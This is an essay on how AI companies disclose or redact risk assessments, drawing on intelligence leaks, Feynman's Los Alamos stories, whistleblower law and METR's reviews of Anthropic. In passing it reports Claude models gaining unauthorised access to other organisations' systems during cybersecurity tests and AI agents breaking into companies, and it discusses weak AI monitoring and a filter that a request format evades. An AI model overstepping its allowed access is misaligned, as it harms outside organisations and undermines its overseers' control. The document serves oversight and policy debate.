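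Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted Top Secret documents in a Discord chat group, and they spread widely in April 2023. Many were about the war in Ukraine. His job was to maintain the network that held them, which didn't require reading them. More than a million people held Top Secret clearances, though the number who could open those particular files isn't public.

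An Air Force investigation found that Teixeira's unit had invited technicians to weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. The briefings gave them more secret information than they needed and made it harder to question what anyone was reading. Supervisors had caught Teixeira looking at intelligence unrelated to his job, and some deliberately withheld part of what they knew when reporting it. The Air Force disciplined 15 people. The Pentagon ordered tighter control of Top Secret documents and better detection of phones in secure rooms.

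In all three cases, the leaker could reach a huge amount of material unrelated to the job, and nobody stopped the copying or browsing in time. Limiting what each person could search would have helped more than denying reports to analysts who had good reason to read them. The cases are therefore weak evidence against giving one document to a few hundred relevant people, but much stronger evidence against putting every document on a network where anyone with a clearance can read it.

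### The warnings about Ukraine

By late 2021 US intelligence agencies believed Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. The Biden administration briefed its allies and then began publishing some of what it knew. In December officials described Russian plans for an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. In January they said Russia had sent operatives to stage an attack it could blame on Ukraine, and in February they described a Russian plan for a fake video with corpses and actors playing mourners. The officials shared these conclusions without saying how they had obtained them. When a reporter asked for evidence of the video plot, the State Department's spokesman replied that his statement was the declassified information.

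The warnings did not prevent the invasion on February 24, 2022. They probably made it harder for Russia to find a believable excuse, and they gave allies time to prepare sanctions, which followed within days. An invasion on that scale would have brought sanctions anyway, so the warnings may mainly have made them faster. As far as the public record shows, the government issued the warnings without exposing its most important sources.

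Before the invasion, several governments doubted that Russia would attack Ukraine. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, later told Le Monde that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would have a monstrous cost and that Russia had other options. Commercial satellites had photographed the Russian troops, so the disagreement was about what Vladimir Putin intended to do with them, and the best evidence on that was secret. Many officials also remembered that the United States had used faulty intelligence about Iraq's weapons to justify a war in 2003.

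Worry about panic and the economy gave Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, another reason to play down the danger. Less than two weeks before the invasion, he publicly asked anyone with definite information about it to share it with Ukraine.

The Americans correctly predicted that Russia would invade Ukraine, but many of them also expected Kyiv to fall within days. The French correctly judged that an invasion would hurt Russia, but wrongly expected Russia not to invade. A reader who had only the American conclusions couldn't have told which ones rested on strong evidence. This is a good reason to publish a confidence level and a rough account of the evidence with each judgment, instead of one overall verdict.

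An AI company that publishes only a risk rating asks for the same kind of trust but has less chance to earn it. Russia's invasion confirmed the US warnings about Ukraine within months. Several years without a catastrophe would be consistent with a company's claim that the risk is very low, but also with a risk of a few percent a year. It also matters that a company's rating usually reassures people about its own product, whereas the US government was warning of a danger.

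### What carries over to AI companies

Government secrecy comes with checks that companies mostly lack.

| Check on government secrets | Nearest equivalent at an AI company |
|---|---|
| Background investigations and clearances | Whatever checks and access levels the company chooses |
| Criminal penalties for leaking secrets | Dismissal or a lawsuit, and sometimes prosecution for stealing trade secrets |
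| Inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within | Outside reviewers, whose access usually depends on the company |
| Legislative committees with a right to reports | Directors and, at Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| A panel that can order an agency to declassify something | No outside body that can routinely order a company to restore a redacted passage |

A duty to report can stop officials from withholding unwelcome findings. According to the IC OIG's *Semiannual Report* (2026), the Director of National Intelligence must send the twice-yearly report by the intelligence agencies' inspector general to the congressional intelligence committees within 30 days of receiving it, though the director can add comments. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are voluntary, and there is no similar guarantee that a legislature will hear about a problem.

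Companies also have more reasons to withhold information than government agencies do. US rules forbid agencies from classifying information to hide mistakes, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. A company is expected to protect its commercial secrets, and outsiders can't easily tell when it is using them as an excuse. Some companies gain from a reputation for openness, and Anthropic disclosed its eleven-month filter gap when it could have tried to say less. But agencies over-classify even under the oversight of inspectors and an appeals panel, so companies with weaker checks will probably redact too much as well.

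AI labs lack the clearances and criminal penalties that protect classified intelligence, which is a reason for more caution about the most dangerous passages. How much more is hard to say, because the three leakers are people those controls failed to stop, and their cases don't show how many others were deterred. A threat model is also easier to leak than a database. Manning had to copy hundreds of thousands of files, but someone who wanted to reveal the format that gets past the invented L4 filter would only have to remember a sentence, so limits on bulk copying wouldn't help.

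The number of readers matters for a secret that short. Suppose each reader independently has a one in a thousand chance of leaking the format in a given year. The chance of at least one leak within a year is about 18% with 200 readers and 86% with 2,000. If the company repairs the filter after two months, the chance of a leak before the repair is about 3% with 200 readers and 28% with 2,000. The one in a thousand figure is invented, and the true rate at an AI company could be far lower. Still, a company might reasonably keep the format to a small group, and it should fix the filter quickly rather than rely on secrecy for long.

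A sensitive detail doesn't justify hiding the rest of the sentence. The tear-line method works without clearances or criminal law, and L4's risk team could use it while drafting the report. The widely shared text would include everything about the missed requests except the name of the format, which would go in a restricted annex. An engineer who thought the format affected another system could ask for the annex. The company would log the request and answer within a few days, giving reasons if it refused.

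The government's appeal process is harder for a company to copy. In the government, a refused requester can appeal to the official's superiors and eventually to someone outside the agency. At a company, the top executives have the same commercial interest as the person who made the redaction. An appeal would be worth much more if it went to someone who doesn't gain from the release, such as a director with no financial stake or an outside reviewer.

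Someone also has to be responsible for acting on what they read. Tenet and the aviation regulator both received warnings about Moussaoui, and neither saw acting on them as their job. If 200 employees read that L4's filter will stay broken for two months after release, each may assume another has objected. The report should therefore name who must respond to each known gap and by what date.

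## What changes when employees and directors can read the full assessment?

Employees who read a full risk report can find errors in it, and they may follow safeguards more carefully because they know what the safeguards are for. They can also make an informed decision about whether to object or resign, and can tell whether the public version is misleading. An engineer can understand the purpose of a filter without reading how to get past it, but nobody can judge a redaction without reading what it removed. Directors can do all of this and can also overrule the chief executive, if they learn about a decision in time.

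### Uranium at Oak Ridge

The physicist Richard Feynman saw what happened when workers on a secret project learned the reasons for their instructions. During the Second World War he worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. He told the story decades later in his memoir *Los Alamos From Below*. The details call for some caution, because Feynman loved a good anecdote and is the hero of most of the ones he tells.

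Workers at the plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were learning to separate out the explosive form of uranium, but the Army wanted to keep knowledge about the bomb within Los Alamos. When the people at Oak Ridge kept getting their measurements wrong, the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting. He saw workers wheeling around a container of uranium solution and asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way. They said they would, and were surprised when he asked whether it would explode.

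The Army had considered the risk of an explosion, and it knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and that the plant would never hold that much in purified form. But it didn't know that water slows down neutrons, the particles that keep a chain reaction going, and so makes them far more effective. Feynman recalled that in water, a hundredth of the amount could start a reaction that would kill people nearby with radiation. The Army's safety assessment was wrong, and the people who could have corrected it worked at another site and weren't supposed to discuss it.

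Los Alamos calculated how much uranium could safely be kept together and sent Feynman to explain. He found the danger was worse than Segrè had reported, because Segrè had noticed a large stack of boxes in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the wall. A colonel wanted him to tell the staff what to do without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that the staff couldn't follow rules they didn't understand, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant unless he could explain the physics. The colonel agreed after five minutes. The staff then set up groups to do their own calculations, and engineers began to redesign the plant.

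The boxes by the wall show why the explanation mattered. Someone who knows only that boxes in a room must be kept apart has no reason to check the room next door unless they also know that neutrons pass through walls. The staff didn't need the design of the bomb to understand this. Similarly, at the company behind the invented L4 model, an engineer who knows why the filter has to cover every conversation is more likely to question a setting that turns it off for some of them, even without knowing which format the filter misses.

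### Feynman's computing group

Feynman's other example is about motivation. At Los Alamos, a group of young technicians ran calculations on IBM punched-card machines. The Army had picked them because they were good at engineering in high school, but told them nothing about what the numbers meant. By Feynman's count, they finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman took over the group, Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, got special permission for him to explain the work. The technicians began working at night without supervision and inventing better methods. They finished the next nine problems in three months, which is nine times as fast.

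The explanation probably accounts for only part of the gain. Feynman's predecessor had been so absorbed in playing with the machines that he stopped supervising anyone, so a new boss would have helped anyway. The group also started running two or three problems at once, on cards of different colours. The technicians may have found improvements like this because they finally understood the task, but the memoir gives no way to separate the causes, and Feynman gives the figures from memory.

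The technicians also learned something inspiring, that they were helping to win a war. Employees who read a risk report may instead learn that their product could help a terrorist, or that their employer has released it with a known fault. That could make them more careful, but it could also make them less willing to work there, so sharing the report may not raise morale.

### Objecting and resigning

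On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi pointed out that this was a request to prepare for a possible slowdown, not to begin one now. A copy of the list made on the first day had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). By the next day there were more than 1,200 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

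Anthropic employees provided 533 of the letter's first-day signatures, nearly half, and Anthropic gives its staff the widest written access to risk reports. The letter is still poor evidence that reading those reports makes people more worried. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, so his staff had little to fear from signing. People who already worry about AI may also be more likely to join Anthropic.

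The signatories included recruiters and account executives as well as senior researchers, and 70 of them left comments. Many wrote about competition between companies or about their own work. Nicholas Joseph leads pretraining at Anthropic, the stage that produces the base models behind Claude. He wrote that the models were doing more of that work every month and that progress had sped up significantly, which he could see from his job without reading a risk report.

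The letter also wasn't much of a rebellion. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was shaken by an attack in which his company's AI agents broke into at least two other companies. He said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". When employees ask for something their bosses also want, we learn little about whether they would object to a decision their bosses had made.

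Jacob Coxon also signed the letter, then resigned from Anthropic on September 8. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that Coxon had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself. The reply that drew the most attention came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger said Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet.

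The Center for AI Safety reported that month that Hubinger nevertheless judged current models to be low-risk. That judgment is consistent with both Anthropic's August risk report and Coxon's alarm, because the report assesses the models Anthropic has, while Coxon objected to the ones it is trying to build. Giving every employee the full report would not have settled that disagreement.

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI in early October is more informative about access, because few people can have known the assessments better. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In The Atlantic, he blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule, and argued that rushing from launch to launch left too little room for care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns,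 Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that OpenAI's trial-and-error method "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

Robinson could object with authority because he knew what was in the reports. But he chose to leave, which suggests that this knowledge had not given him enough influence over the pace of releases. His case can't show how most readers react, because newspapers don't report on employees who find an assessment convincing and go back to work.

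### Can staff correct a misleading public version?

Anthropic expects employees who have read the full report to speak up if the public version leaves out too much for outsiders to judge the risk. For this to work, an employee has to compare two long documents, notice what is missing, decide that it matters, and tell someone who can act on it.

Suppose one reader in twenty would notice that the public version of the L4 report is misleading, and one in fifty of those would say so. Each reader would have a one in a thousand chance of raising the alarm, the same odds as in the earlier example of a leak, so the chance that at least one of 200 readers would do so is again about 18%. Adding readers would raise that chance but also make a leak more likely. Making the same 200 readers ten times as willing to speak would raise it to about 87% without making a leak more likely. These numbers are invented,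 and the calculation assumes that readers act independently, which overstates the chance of an alarm because colleagues share the same incentives.

One of those incentives is equity, the shares or options that AI companies give their staff. If an employee who reads the full assessment finds that the public report is misleading, that finding could delay a release or frighten investors, and the employee would lose money. Most people in that position would find it easier to accept that a redaction was harmless, though they wouldn't lie about it.

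Contracts are the other obstacle. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism, in ways that could discourage staff from publicly raising safety concerns. The promise doesn't cover confidentiality clauses, which forbid revealing information. An L4 engineer under the same terms could say publicly that the company's report was misleading, but not that the filter misses one dangerous request in ten. The company could disagree, and outsiders would have no way to tell who was right.

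Anthropic's staff can anonymously report a suspected breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, they can take it to a director. The board gets a quarterly update on all such reports, including those the company couldn't substantiate, so management can't keep a complaint from directors by rejecting it.

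However, this process covers only breaches of the policy, and the policy commits Anthropic only to "aim to minimize" redactions, so a misleading redaction might not count as a breach. Anthropic could fix this by letting anyone who has read the full text object to a redaction, and by sending those objections unedited to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can order an outside review. It could also publish how many objections it receives. When the Future of Life Institute asked Anthropic about its whistleblowing policy in the *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), the company replied that it expected to share more in the near future. Its scaling policy now outlines the process but doesn't commit the company to publishing how often staff use it.

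The best-documented objection to a redaction in the August report came from Claude, which owns no shares and has signed no contract. Employees may also have objected, but their feedback goes to the board and the Trust, so outsiders can't see whether any of them agreed with Claude.

### OpenAI's old exit agreements

Contracts used to be a much bigger obstacle at OpenAI. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. They also couldn't reveal that the promise existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in the company, refused to sign and said the equity was worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report, Altman said he was embarrassed and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity. The company dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

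The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter about a "right to warn". They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticizing them over risks, and to give people an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish people who reveal confidential information about risks after every other option has failed.

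Anthropic's current policy largely allows employees to criticize the company. They can report concerns anonymously to executives and, in some cases, a director, but the policy provides no such route to regulators or independent experts. It also promises no protection to people who reveal confidential information as a last resort. Any company would find that promise difficult to make, because it would have to trust each employee to judge when the other routes had failed and which details were safe to publish.

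Six of the 13 signatories of the 2024 letter were anonymous, compared with fewer than a quarter of those who signed the 2026 letter on its first day. Staff may have become less afraid, or fewer may have wanted anonymity because the 2026 letter, unlike the 2024 one, didn't criticise their employers.

### Who the law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, imposes reporting duties on AI companies and protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. The protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has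 violated SB 53, which among other things bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting process and give monthly updates to employees who use it.

SB 53 protects the team that writes a risk report better than it protects most of the people who might read it. Suppose an engineer who works on L4's billing system reads about the missed requests. An older Californian law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation, so the engineer would have some protection for telling the attorney general that the public report was misleading. But if the report was accurate and the engineer's only concern was that the release was dangerous, the older law might not help, and SB 53 doesn't cover the engineer.

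Earlier versions of the bill also covered contractors. Legislators removed them as one of several changes "to address opposition concerns", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed. The committee noted that this left outside red-teamers and auditors without the protection, but didn't say which objection led to the change. Business groups had argued that existing law already protected whistleblowers, and that "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective a test for research where experts disagree about the risks.

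Contractors can be well placed to notice faults such as Anthropic's eleven-month filter gap, but SB 53 would not have protected a contractor who reported that gap to the state.

European law covers more people. An EU directive from 2019 protects contractors, former workers, job applicants and shareholders as well as employees, and since August 2, 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. Whistleblowers can go straight to an authority, and they can go public if the authority doesn't act in time or if they have good reason to believe the danger is imminent. They must be reporting a breach of the law, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a seriously inadequate assessment could count as a breach. It is less clear how much the directive would help someone whose employer and job are both in San Francisco.

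US federal law has more gaps. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the business groups cited as an existing protection for people who report dangers to the public, mainly covers fraud against shareholders. A 2016 law on trade secrets is more useful because it lets people report a suspected violation of law by disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, whatever their contract says. It doesn't protect someone who gives the same document to a journalist.

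Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill covered contractors and protected reports of a substantial and specific danger to public safety even if the company had broken no law. Protecting such reports would fill the largest gap in California's rules, because many decisions to release a risky model are legal.

### Leaks and spies

Companies also have good reason to restrict what their staff can read. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with technology companies in China. To avoid detection, he pasted the material into a note-taking app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account.

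Ding's job gave him legitimate access to confidential information about that technology. A need-to-know rule might have stopped Chelsea Manning from reading embassy cables, but it would have done less to stop Ding. The same is true of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who passed secrets to the Soviet Union. Restricting a risk report to people who need it would reduce the number of potential spies, but the remaining readers would be the people who understood it best.

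An AI company can let 200 people read a report and still limit careless copying if they read it on a system that records who opened it and blocks downloads. Feynman recalled a colleague at Los Alamos who got tired of going to the guarded library, so he kept a copy of every document in nine filing cabinets in his office. All nine opened with the same combination, the first digits of the mathematical constant *e*, which Feynman guessed.

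The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had limited which staff could see sensitive algorithms and new products, partly out of fear of foreign spies. During work on the o1 model, employees had to check that colleagues belonged to the project before discussing it in shared offices. This is a sensible way to protect a training method from rivals, but it also means that researchers outside the project can't notice safety problems with it. A company that restricts projects in this way therefore has more reason to circulate those projects' risk assessments.

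Punishing leaks can do similar harm. Bot Mutiny also mentioned reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, with no reported link to Robinson's departure. OpenAI may have been right to dismiss them, but colleagues who don't know exactly what the three did may become nervous about sharing any safety document, even with someone entitled to read it.

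Anthropic plans to keep records of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for problems, including worrying behaviour by insiders. Good monitoring could let a company keep the full assessment open to many readers, since it would catch more leakers. But staff would need to know that a complaint to a regulator won't trigger the same alert as a message to a competitor.

### What directors can find out

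OpenAI's board removed Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it basically impossible to know how well they were working.

According to the journalist Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), Altman told the directors that a safety panel run jointly with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had approved only one. Hagey also reports that an employee stopped a director leaving a six-hour board meeting to ask about a test of GPT-4 in India. Microsoft had started the test without the panel's approval, and nobody had mentioned it in the meeting.

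In the first case a director learned the truth because she asked for a document, and in the second because an employee happened to meet a director in a corridor. A company can arrange for directors to receive such documents and hear from employees routinely. Anthropic's directors receive the full risk report and the internal criticism of it without having to ask, a clear improvement on what Toner described. Anthropic also hopes to have outside reviews finished before directors consider a report, so that they can compare an independent opinion with management's.

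Going to the board can still be risky for an employee. OpenAI fired the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, accusing him of leaking. He said the company had earlier given him a formal warning for sending directors a memo about its weak security. OpenAI denied that he lost his job for raising concerns. Directors could make such contact safer by regularly meeting the employees who write each risk report, without executives in the room, so that nobody has to take the unusual step of approaching the board.

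The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dispute over Altman for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had removed him because they no longer trusted him, not because they were concerned about product safety. It also found that his conduct had not required his removal. The dispute therefore doesn't prove that the board had missed a danger.

But the dispute's outcome shows why directors need staff to be well informed too. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. They complained that the directors had never given them written evidence for the accusations. Many also had money at stake, because a planned share sale valuing the company at about $86 billion was in doubt. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

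L4's directors could face a smaller version of this if they delayed the March release because of the filter. Employees who had seen only a rating of "low" would have little reason to support the board. If they had read about the missed requests and the late repair, they would not have to take the decision on trust.

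## Can outside reviewers stand in for the public?

An outside reviewer who had read the whole L4 report could tell the public that the filter has a serious known fault and that the "low" rating is too generous, without naming the format that gets through. The public would then not have to rely on the company's word alone. But they would have to trust the reviewer, and the company usually decides what the reviewer can read and publish.

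Most of the public evidence on how well outside reviewers can stand in for the public comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic, which began in 2025. In the most thorough review so far, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful.

### METR's first reviews

Anthropic argued in its pilot report that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions the models take on their own that could contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so METR could see exactly what would be withheld from the public. METR agreed with the rating and said it had never had so much access in an evaluation.

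The next review covered Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) judged five redactions on their scope, justification, balance and materiality. Those tests can give different answers about the same redaction. Suppose L4's company removes the whole sentence about missed requests:

- Scope: the company removed too much, since it could have left out only the name of the format.
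- Justification: public safety is a good reason to hide the format, but not to hide the one-in-ten figure.
- Balance: readers lose the most important fact in the document, and the company prevents no more harm than it would by hiding the format alone.
- Materiality: a competent reader who saw the sentence might reject the "low" rating.

A reviewer who asked only whether the company had a good reason might let this redaction through.

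Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 report while METR was reviewing it. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February 11 version and the new text it received on March 3. Publishing both is good practice, because a review of the corrected text alone would make the original look better than it was.

In May 2026, METR reviewed the chapter on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because later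 evidence, including METR's own tests, showed that the model couldn't do the research in question.

If METR had published only the word "agree", readers would have learned none of this.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic had not asked for comment on any specific redactions in the chapter. The chapter still relied heavily on private evidence, including internal tests and the staff survey, and METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have left that evidence out. A company can withhold a great deal without redacting anything by leaving evidence out of the report from the start, and Anthropic's duty to disclose its redactions doesn't cover such omissions.

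### Four companies and a veto

For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and read their chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces METR's summary of the process. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve which of its private evidence METR published. The public report's six main findings cover what harmful actions AI agents could take, why they might try, and whether they would have the opportunity.

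In October, METR did what Jurkovic and colleagues called a relatively lightweight review of the misalignment chapter in Anthropic's August report. Anthropic suggested minor changes, which improved the wording and some of the methods but altered no conclusions. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do more harm. They thought Anthropic's report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

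They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that appeared only in the internal version. An outsider who had read everything Anthropic published about its monitoring would have been too optimistic. Jurkovic and colleagues corrected that impression without publishing the examples, which makes this the best case in METR's record of a reviewer doing what the public could not do for itself.

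Anthropic had the power to veto the review and, to its credit, didn't use it. But veto power makes the public record hard to interpret, because outsiders see only the reviews a company allowed and may never hear of the others.

### What a company finds when it prepares for reviewers

Outside reviewers can be useful before they read anything, because a lab may find its own mistakes while preparing material for them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth incident, from January. Staff noticed the omission in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then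 searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

The company might have found the fourth incident anyway, but nobody noticed the gap during the first search. People who must hand over a complete set of records have a reason to check that it is complete. Someone asked to collect all of L4's traffic for an outside reviewer might likewise notice that one stream has no filter.

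### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, or about half a year's work for one person. They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

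Brinsa reported that METR got more access than it had expected, although Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR learned when new models had become available to most of Anthropic's employees, so it could put models Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR said it would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

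The main evidence that METR could publish was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate was 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. A reader with only these figures could reasonably believe that the pace of progress had doubled or that it had barely increased.

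METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins by disclosing that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information they removed. METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

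METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. This makes the redactions matter more, because another team could have read the same files and come up with a different number, and readers can't tell how different it would have been.

Sato, a METR employee, listed what METR had removed from the public text of its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, including extra details about a checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. The removals didn't affect METR's conclusions or tone. Sato thought it was reasonable for OpenAI to review the text because METR hadn't intended it as robust formal oversight. That defence doesn't apply when a company offers a reviewer's verdict as a substitute for publishing the evidence.

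### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic had already told the public in its August risk report that AI had sped up the company's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". News coverage presented this as fairly definite. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that the company did not yet believe its work was moving twice as fast. In the private version of the report, from which METR derived its figure of 1.97, Anthropic was less certain, writing that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

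Anthropic thought its central estimate, just below two, was more likely to be too high than too low, so it presumably put the chance of exceeding two at less than half. That could still be 30%, and few people who read "not yet" would guess a number that high. In the public version, Anthropic presented its best guess as if it were close to certain.

Whether this redaction was material depends on what the reader was trying to decide. The missing words probably made no difference to someone who only wanted to know whether the catastrophic risk was low, since METR read both versions and agreed that the risk was low.

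They mattered much more to someone asking whether Anthropic had reached its threshold for automated research. METR thought it plausibly had, but a competent reader who saw only the public version would have had little reason to think so. The redaction was therefore material to the threshold question, though not to the overall rating. A reviewer should judge a redaction against each decision that depends on the passage, since a company can have an overall rating of "low" and still be close to one of its own limits.

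By November, Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra (2026) noted in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and had not seen the unredacted version. Based on the public text, she thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

She may be right, but the public evidence doesn't settle it. As Cotra explains the policy, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly be due to AI doing that research. METR measured the increase from a period that was relatively slow for Anthropic, which may make the increase look larger. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then by simple addition AI alone sped up progress by a factor of 1.8. Resolving these points requires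 knowing what caused the speed-up, and Anthropic redacted some of the evidence on that.

The public waited 83 days, from August 14 to November 5, to learn about the private wording. Outside review was useful here because METR had read both versions and published the difference, and Anthropic did not stop it from doing so. But Anthropic could have avoided the delay by publishing the sentence in August, since it contains nothing a rival could use to build a better model.

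### When commercial secrecy is a good reason

Anthropic had a stronger case for some of the November redactions. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it received, which included measurements from training, how much computing power went to each type of work, and forecasts of a future model's performance. A competitor could use these to decide where to spend its own money. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but was willing to accept them in order to get the study.

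There is also a safety argument for this kind of secrecy. If AI progress is already dangerously fast, information that speeds up other developers could make everyone less safe. But Anthropic would have a commercial reason to hide the same information even if it didn't care about safety, so outsiders can't learn much from the stated motive. They should ask how much each passage would help a rival, just as they would ask how much a biological detail would help an attacker.

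By that test, how much computing power Anthropic devotes to each stage of training is sensitive, but a broad conclusion about what might slow progress is much less so. Mowshowitz regretted that Anthropic had removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Some of it may have contained trade secrets, but the public needs at least its conclusions, because an acceleration that is about to hit a limit is much less worrying than one that can continue.

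Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster. Brinsa reports that he acknowledged the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish also co-founded the company, which makes it harder for outsiders to be confident that safety came first.

METR could reduce the damage by publishing both the estimate it reached from all the evidence and the one it would have reached from the public evidence alone. If the first were 2 and the second 1.5, readers would know how much they were taking on trust. METR came close to this in May, when it told readers it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied on the company's report. Publishing the second estimate might occasionally reveal something about a secret, but usually very little.

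### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

Six weeks before the November study, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that reviewers should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. She wrote that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control over AI, and that companies' claims about it are too vague to verify. Reviewers should therefore act less like auditors and more like scientists, who propose hypotheses, gather evidence and let others inspect it. Readers would still have to trust that a reviewer wasn't lying, but they could form their own views on the difficult judgments.

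Cotra expects three benefits from this:

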